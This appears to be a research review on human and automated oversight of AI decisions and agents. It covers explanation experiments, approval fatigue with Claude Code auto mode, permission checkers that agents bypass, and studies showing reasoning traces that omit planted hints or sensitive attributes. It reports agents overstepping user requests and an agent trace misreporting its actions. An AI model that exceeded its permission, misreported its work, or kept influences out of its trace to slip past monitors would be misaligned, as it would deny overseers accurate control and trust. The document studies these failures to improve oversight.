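The most direct test of partial explanations is *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). It combines the two ideas above by leaving out part of the explanation so that people have to think. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with either no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

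Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main benefit had come from making people fill in the gap, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance the most. On these tasks, having the missing information seems to have helped people more than the extra thinking prompted by its absence.

This result is still fairly encouraging for the lender. It can't give its reviewers a full explanation of a large model, so it must choose between a partial explanation and none. But a suggested path or spelling is much easier to check than a prediction that someone will default.

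The lender would also have to count the correct suggestions that reviewers reject. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers see 99 correct suggestions for every wrong one. The lender would therefore lose money on an explanation that raised the detection rate by ten percentage points if it also raised the share of correct suggestions rejected from 2% to 3.1%.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested another kind of incomplete explanation in hard mazes, a highlighted path that stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. The 16 people who saw this over-relied less than people who saw written directions or no explanation. The study did not establish a difference between them and people who saw the full highlighted path, but 16 people may have been too few to detect one.

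For another 15 people, the path turned blue after the wall. Each of them saw three wrong answers, and none of them accepted any. If these 45 cases were independent, the 95% upper bound on overreliance would be about 6%. They were not independent, because one careful person accounts for three of them. Counting people instead of cases, the share who would accept at least one of three wrong answers could still be as high as 18%.

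The result shows that overreliance can nearly disappear when a mistake is obvious. But the maze program could mark the mistake only because the researchers knew where it was. A lender's system that could reliably mark its own errors could also correct them, so it would have little need for a reviewer.

These studies also measured "need for cognition", a personality scale for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The evidence on it is inconsistent:

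- In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations.
- In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing helped both groups to pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The rate rose from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. On the complete task, only the first group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%.
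- In the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find the interaction they had predicted on the hard task. An exploratory analysis of the medium task suggested that explanations made less difference to people who enjoy thinking.
- In a loan task, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition.

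The cost-benefit account allows for all of these results. Someone who enjoys thinking may check a medium maze without help, and so gain nothing from the highlights, but may also be the only one willing to work through a demanding explanation. Because the account fits every pattern, it doesn't help the lender choose staff. On this evidence, the lender would do better to make checking easier than to hire people who enjoy thinking.

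### Written reasons

Language models can now easily write a fluent rationale for any recommendation, but the recommendation can still be hard to check.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people. Participants read a short profile and judged whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They all saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

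Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who got neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than people who got only the prediction, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extreme persuasion made people slower but did not raise reliance further, perhaps because they found the exaggerated style unconvincing. People who got no reasons were fairly good at following the AI more when it was right, and those who got reasons were less good at this, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

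The neutral result is more worrying because a lender could forbid its system to use manipulative language and still end up with reviewers who agree too readily. The participants did so even though they learned after every case whether they had been right, and loan reviewers usually don't get that feedback.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. According to the paper, these results don't establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

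If the AI were right 80% of the time, these rates would make about 64% of final decisions right without explanations and 67% with them. Accepting every recommendation would make 80% right. The explanations would look like an improvement only because they led people to follow the AI's recommendations more often.

People still have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They switched to the suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People with no experience of AI switched to right suggestions especially often when the explanation was a text (77%) or a bar chart (73%), compared with 51% and 53% for experienced people. Experienced people also switched to wrong suggestions less often, 32% of the time compared with 40% for the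 others.

So people can get some useful information from a recommendation without an explanation, and the type of explanation matters less to those who know the technology. This is a reason to be cautious about tests on newcomers, because the lender's reviewers will see thousands of recommendations within weeks.

Reasons may be more useful for purposes other than spotting errors. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which prose versions of SHAP attributions greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not change whether they agreed with it. Better understanding could help the nurse write an appeal even if it didn't help a reviewer spot the error. The prose would have to be true, though. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about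 misinformation more often than honest ones did.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found that explanations directly reduced how often wrong advice misled people, but also raised people's trust in the AI and led them to attribute more of the responsibility to it. A reviewer who feels that the system has already justified a decision may be less willing to answer for it, so an explanation that helps reviewers catch errors could also weaken accountability.

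Confidence scores also have a mixed record. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding the AI's confidence to the explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. An earlier experiment by some of Marusich's team, published in 2024, found that information about the AI's uncertainty improved decisions compared with the prediction alone. A score of 55% at least gives a reviewer a reason to look harder, whereas a language model can write an equally confident explanation whether the score is 55% or 95%.

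### Real proposals at MIT Solve

Most of these experiments used invented tasks, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports one run inside a real competition at MIT Solve, a platform that funds ventures with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community screened 48 proposals for improving health equity. They decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard and could go on to the next round.

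Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: working without AI, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and seeing that recommendation with a written rationale.

Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When the AI gave a rationale, they followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which they could check against facts in the application. Experts were affected about as much as the other evaluators.

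This pattern is roughly what one would expect if people rely on reasons most where they can't check them. The cost-benefit account explains why people fail to check, but not why a written rationale should make them agree more. Written directions through a maze had no such effect, but they contained no argument, whereas GPT-4's rationales gave evaluators an argument that could convince them. Lane and colleagues point out that these rationales were plausible text and did not reveal how the model had reached its recommendation.

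The increase may not all be overreliance. Nobody can say for certain whether a proposal was innovative enough, so some evaluators may have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, the experiment shows that a rationale can change experts' real decisions, though it provides no evidence that the decisions improved.

The data on mouse activity were more encouraging. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny. But evaluators weren't assigned to click more, so those who already disagreed may also have been looking for support for their view.

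A small-business lender could apply this distinction. If the AI's reason for refusing a loan is "turnover fell by 30%", a reviewer can check it against the accounts. If the reason is "the business plan lacks a convincing strategy", the reviewer can only agree or disagree, and fluent wording makes agreement more likely. The lender might show the AI's reasons for the factual parts and ask reviewers to judge the rest before they see the AI's opinion.

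### Unfair recommendations

An explanation could also help people notice discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and decided each person's occupation with the help of an AI's recommendation. The AI's explanation highlighted the words that supposedly mattered. For some participants these were words about the job, and for others they were words that revealed gender.

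People thought the system was less fair when the highlights pointed to gender, and they overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the highlights looked relevant to the job, people tended to leave stereotyped errors uncorrected. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They were reacting to whether the explanation looked fair, and overriding a stereotyped recommendation is a mistake when the recommendation is correct.

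A lender can partly choose what an explanation reveals. The postcode rule in the previous section disappeared from an attribution when the lender picked a convenient baseline. A reviewer who might have objected to "postcode" would probably find the refusal fair if the explanation showed only "income", so an auditor shouldn't take the reviewer's lack of objections as evidence that the model is fair.

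In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants showed less gender bias when they used the fair AI, although their own biases still affected their decisions.

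In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. This is a different problem from failing to notice an error. A loan officer might see that a recommendation disadvantages women and still follow it, believing that the bank wants the most profitable choice. A clear instruction from the bank might change the officer's decision, but a better explanation wouldn't.

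The experiment also suggests that money for fairness is better spent on improving the AI than on human oversight, since making the AI fairer improved the outcome more than having a professional oversee an unfair one.

### What short tasks can show about daily work

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. If people with highlighted paths accept fewer wrong answers than people without them, the highlights are very probably the reason. A lender that compared two branches with different software could not rule out that one branch had better staff. Experimenters also know which answers are wrong, while the lender often doesn't.

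The size of an effect is much harder to generalize. Vasconcelos and colleagues used four exits partly because random guessing would produce 50% overreliance with two options but 25% with four. An overreliance rate of 48% therefore means something different when people choose among ten ingredients than when they choose between "approve" and "refuse".

The participants also encountered AI errors unusually often. The simulated AIs were wrong on a fifth or a quarter of the questions, which regularly reminded people to be careful. The lender's model is wrong only once in a hundred decisions. A reviewer who checked 20 of them, the number participants worked through in Marusich and colleagues' study, would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one error. After a few hundred correct decisions, accepting the next one without looking may feel reasonable, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

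The experiments were also short. The nutrition task took 15 minutes on average, and most people finished the study of persuasive explanations within 20 minutes. Neither could show what happens after reviewers have checked ninety files an hour for six months. They might learn which explanations tend to accompany errors, or they might stop reading explanations altogether.

Online workers also differ from loan officers in what they know and what they risk. A loan officer may have spoken to the applicant and can consider facts that the model didn't have. But an officer who overrules the system may have to justify the decision to a manager, as some advisers in Polish employment offices found. Participants in the maze experiments didn't face this pressure. The MIT Solve result suggests that expertise alone doesn't protect people from persuasive reasons, at least on questions of judgement.

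Researchers use so many errors to keep their studies affordable. To test whether an explanation raises the detection rate from 60% to 70%, for example, they need about 350 wrong decisions in each group by the usual statistical standards. At an error rate of 1%, that means about 70,000 decisions in total, or nearly 6,000 hours of review at five minutes each, which few universities could pay for.

The lender makes 70,000 decisions in about two days, so it could run such an experiment. It could assign explanations at random to the reviewers it already employs and continue until the novelty had worn off. The main expense would be finding out which decisions were wrong. To save money, the lender could plant files with known errors among the real ones, provided that the planted files were rare and ordinary enough that reviewers didn't recognise them as tests.

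## Experiments on people who check the work of AI agents

An AI agent does a task in a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running programs and editing files. Someone who checks its work has to judge every action instead of one recommendation. Suppose the lender's agent takes 30 steps to fetch an applicant's records, compute her debt ratio and draft a letter. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, about one application in four will contain at least one mistake.

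Agents can also do harm before anyone checks their work, for example by deleting a file or sending a letter, whereas a wrong recommendation has no effect until somebody accepts it. People therefore either read a record of the work afterwards or approve actions while the agent works, and researchers have tested both.

### Reading the record of a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

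Magentic-UI produces a trace that contains its plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

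Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and it was sometimes wrong. In one attempt to order a pizza, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket when it had added only two, and the participant believed the trace.

In the second study, the researchers tested three shorter displays they had made by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

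| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What must be true for the answer to be right, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

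### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly. For example, it can misread a price, and a flowchart would not show the mistake.

The nurse's refusal could look just as reasonable. A careful clerk would also "fetch credit file, compute debt ratio, compare with policy", and those steps don't show that the file contains someone else's debts. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path exposed an error because people could see it run into a wall. A flowchart of an agent's work leaves out the information people would need to spot an error in the same way.

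Hiding the process can also make checking harder. Some participants felt lost when the specification separated the evidence from the order of events, and one found an error by noticing that the process lacked a necessary step. An outline of the process can therefore reveal a missing step, but it is much less useful for finding a step that went wrong. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and a list of completed actions can easily leave this out.

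Experienced programmers make a similar inference. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, many of whom treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it later did. This saves a lot of reading, but it is reliable only if the agent followed the plan.

### Faster checks that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. The new interface listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

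The results are reported as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When people correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second reduction gives a g of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

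| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

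People made 48 judgements with each interface, so the rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements. The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that the gain came from judging two fewer right answers to be wrong.

A study of twelve people is too small to show whether the new interface helps. The interval for accuracy ranges from a medium loss to a large gain. By the calculation in the previous section, a study needs about 350 wrong decisions per group to establish a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 70%, and this one had 24. The saving in time is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero and the comparison covers only the errors that people found, which may have differed between interfaces. Many participants also searched the web and redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a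 difference between the interfaces.

Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. It is based on a comparison of 11 missed errors with 11 others, which treats them as independent even though the same person could have missed several. Still, the effect has a plausible explanation. The researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick.

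This could cost the lender more than the saved time is worth. At a dollar a minute, the average saving of 12 seconds comes to about 20 cents per case. If reviewers refer cases they feel unsure about to a senior colleague, misplaced confidence would keep some errors from reaching that colleague.

### Busy reviewers who check the wrong thing

A larger experiment shows more precisely where checking fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

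Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but many of the checks could not have exposed the mistake. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

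In 23 cases people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five they tested for an unrelated problem, and in another five they produced evidence of the mistake but misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This suggests giving reviewers a specific test, such as comparing dates of birth, instead of telling them to review the file. But someone must have thought of that kind of error beforehand.

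An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the lender's reviewers may miss mistakes, because they would rarely see a wrong decision that made them more careful.

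Results improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed is easy enough to be worth trying.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

People who approve an agent's actions as it works see mostly harmless requests and are prone to the decision fatigue described earlier, often called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval fatigue. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent and can ask for permission before running a command.

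A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a study they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic then ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands.

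| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. So the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

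Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands, because even fairly fresh testers approved about five in six. The size of the decline is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

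With 1,053 people, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance matters little. It is less clear how well the testers represent people at work. They used a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so on the cost-benefit account in the previous section, they had little reason to check. A developer protecting a year's work might check more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

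Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It did not report how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and the formula for the value of a review requires those figures. An independent team should repeat the comparison with commands that Anthropic has not seen.

The prompts may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts typically show a command and not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Anthropic described its test commands as clearly dangerous, so the missing information probably matters more in everyday use, where users approve 97% of prompts. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people attributed some of their approvals to habit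 and time pressure.

### A narrower gap in an independent experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much smaller difference between human and automated review. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

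People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. In another group, an automated check let some actions through and referred the rest to people, who blocked 53.9% of the seven. The check referred all seven every time, so people approved the 46% that went through.

Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's because they saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds. Some of those actions were also a matter of taste. For example, more than 80% of people in both groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might have welcomed.

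Anthropic's automated check could refuse an action, while Yan's could only ask a person about it. If the lender's checker refers doubtful letters to an overloaded clerk, the protection will depend on how well the clerk reviews them.

A third group wrote rules in advance for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. This suggests that people often put off a decision and then approve the action, but the comparison is weaker than the others because Yan assigned some of this group without randomising.

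Better-timed checks could make oversight less of a burden. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. People may have finished faster without catching more errors.

### What an automated checker can see

Automated checks have already replaced many human approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan by November 2026.

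Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the checker into a bad decision. When it restored both the explanations and the results, the checker got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. This resembles the MIT Solve result, in which a fluent rationale made human evaluators more likely to agree.

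Leaving out this information also has a drawback. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A similar checker at the lender might confirm that a refusal letter followed policy without seeing the merged credit file the refusal was based on.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that checkers did better when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. For these errors, a clear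 statement of permission helps more than an explanation of the agent's reasoning.

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without going through the checker, because programmers can normally review and undo these edits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, and 93 of the 253 actions that changed something bypassed the checker in this way. If dangerous actions bypassed the checker at the same rate and it blocked 89% of the rest, it would block only 56% of dangerous actions overall.

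*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, which has a similar gap. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval, so the automated reviewer never checked them. It approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, which left people with three requests to handle instead of 720. In tests with invented cases of overstepping, the reviewer caught 90.3%, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

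### Who checks the checker

A second automated checker could catch some of the first one's mistakes, but someone would still have to find out how often both fail. People can do this by reviewing a sample of the actions the checker approved. The sample should also include actions that bypassed the checker, since its approvals are not evidence about those.

The result depends on how well people review the sample. If they caught as few errors as Anthropic's testers, finding none in the sample would rule out much less. But they can work under much better conditions than the testers did, because no agent is waiting for an answer and they can see the full record and take their time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have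 gone to work that noticing the mistake created.

Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, would test both the checker and the reviewers. The lender would have to keep planting them, because people who rarely review may lose the ability to do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who oversee agents come to rely on shortcuts that weaken their judgement.

When approval is automated, no person decides on the particular action, so responsibility for a mistake has to rest with whoever chose the checker, its threshold and the actions that bypass it. Those choices involve trade-offs that users may not know about. For example, OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in its automated code reviewer to reduce false alarms, because people stop using tools that raise too many.

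Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. These reviews only work if they are rare and separate from routine approvals, because a reviewer who sees a dangerous change after fifty harmless prompts will probably approve it.

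## Tests of reasoning traces and audits on models with known faults

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing what caused the decision, and researchers usually don't know this for a large model. They therefore plant a cause themselves, by adding a hint to a question or training a habit into a model, and check whether an explanation or an audit reveals it. The lender could do the same by adding a note to some files saying that a senior manager expects a refusal. If its system then refused applicants it would otherwise have accepted, the lender could count how many of the explanations for those refusals mention the note.

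### How often a trace mentions a planted hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

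Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The five written hints made models switch to that answer 10,276 times. An AI judge read the trace for each switch and decided whether it showed that the answer depended on the hint. The judge found that 69.7% of these traces did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

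Young also scored the traces more leniently, mostly by searching for telltale words such as "professor".

| Hint | Traces that showed reliance on it, according to the AI judge | Traces that passed the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose B in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags that list B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
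| "The automated grader expects B" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Unauthorised access to the answer key shows B" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the tests with the professor's opinion, nearly every trace passed the lenient test, but only about half made clear that the answer depended on that opinion. A reviewer who only needs to know that someone tried to influence the decision could use either kind of trace, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know that the influence affected it.

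DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of faithfulness, and the model may have changed between the tests. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the scoring rule. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer. In those cases, a trace that left out the hint was not unfaithful.

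A trace can also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that incompleteness accounts for part of the apparent unfaithfulness in these tests. An omission is still serious if the missing part is the reason for the refusal.

The largest gap in Young's study was between the trace and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a model asked to pick one of four letters has little reason to discuss a hint in its answer. Whatever the cause, a lender that stores the traces and sends applicants only the final answer could be withholding the more informative text.

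Many researchers still treat reasoning traces, usually called chains of thought (CoT) in technical writing, as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that researchers treated CoT as a way to interpret the model in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used it, and in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

### Working that has to appear in the trace

Theory gives good reason to expect better results on harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes, so any longer calculation has to go through the text, which serves as scratch paper. If a harmful plan takes that much reasoning, some of the reasoning must appear in the trace, although people may not be able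 to understand it.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable. They accept that traces are incomplete and recommend monitoring them as one safety measure among several.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suspected that the hints in earlier tests were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without any working, so its reasoning trace need not show any.

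METR gave three models maths problems that they had got wrong in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made correct guesses very unlikely, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how likely each model was to solve the clue without writing anything down.

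METR examined 21,272 runs on clues that the models couldn't solve without a trace. It found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the working. This standard is relaxed, since a trace that attributed the numbers to a dream but showed the correct calculation would pass. Under the strict standard, which requires the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

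METR then asked another AI model to read the traces, without seeing the original prompt, and decide whether a clue had been involved. The model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did about as well on easy clues, even though the traces for those were often unfaithful by the strict standard.

Suppose that 1% of the lender's decisions were based on something improper and a detector worked equally well on them. Each month it would flag about 9,900 of the 10,000 improper decisions, along with 37,600 proper ones. Only one flag in five would be correct, but reviewing the flagged decisions would take about 4,000 hours, compared with 83,000 for reviewing every decision.

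The lender shouldn't expect such good results. METR's problems were too hard for the models, so a trace that reached the right answer without a real solution would have looked odd, whereas an improper refusal may look much like a proper one. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

### Influences that need no working

A postcode can raise an applicant's risk score without the model needing to write out any intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied influences of this kind in medical diagnosis.

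Let p₁ be the chance that a model gives a certain answer when the prompt includes an attribute, such as the patient's sex, and p₀ the chance when it doesn't. If p₁ is larger, the share of those answers that the attribute influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if a model reaches the right diagnosis 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is 20%. If 1% of the traces behind those diagnoses mention that sex mattered, the traces reveal at most a twentieth of its influence.

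Bürger and colleagues tested four openly available models. To exclude traces that merely justify an answer the model had already reached, they separately examined cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without a trace. Among the correct diagnoses in these cases, sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

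This is consistent with METR's result. METR's models had to work out a difficult clue, and their reasoning about it appeared in the trace, whereas a patient's sex can change a diagnosis while the model is reasoning about something else. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces are reliable only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the influence itself.

For the lender, this suggests that traces will be least useful for detecting discrimination. Planning a fraud takes lengthy reasoning, but a model can penalise night-shift workers slightly in every decision without mentioning it in the trace. The lender can detect this without traces by running the same applications with and without the job title and comparing the refusal rates. This method can't establish whether the job title affected a particular applicant, so it would help an auditor more than someone appealing a refusal.

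Even when a trace contains the relevant information, its reader may misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to assess a model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. They rated 42% of one model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% they would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across three models, they caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A human expert who received the same material agreed with the original human labels much more closely than the AI judges did.

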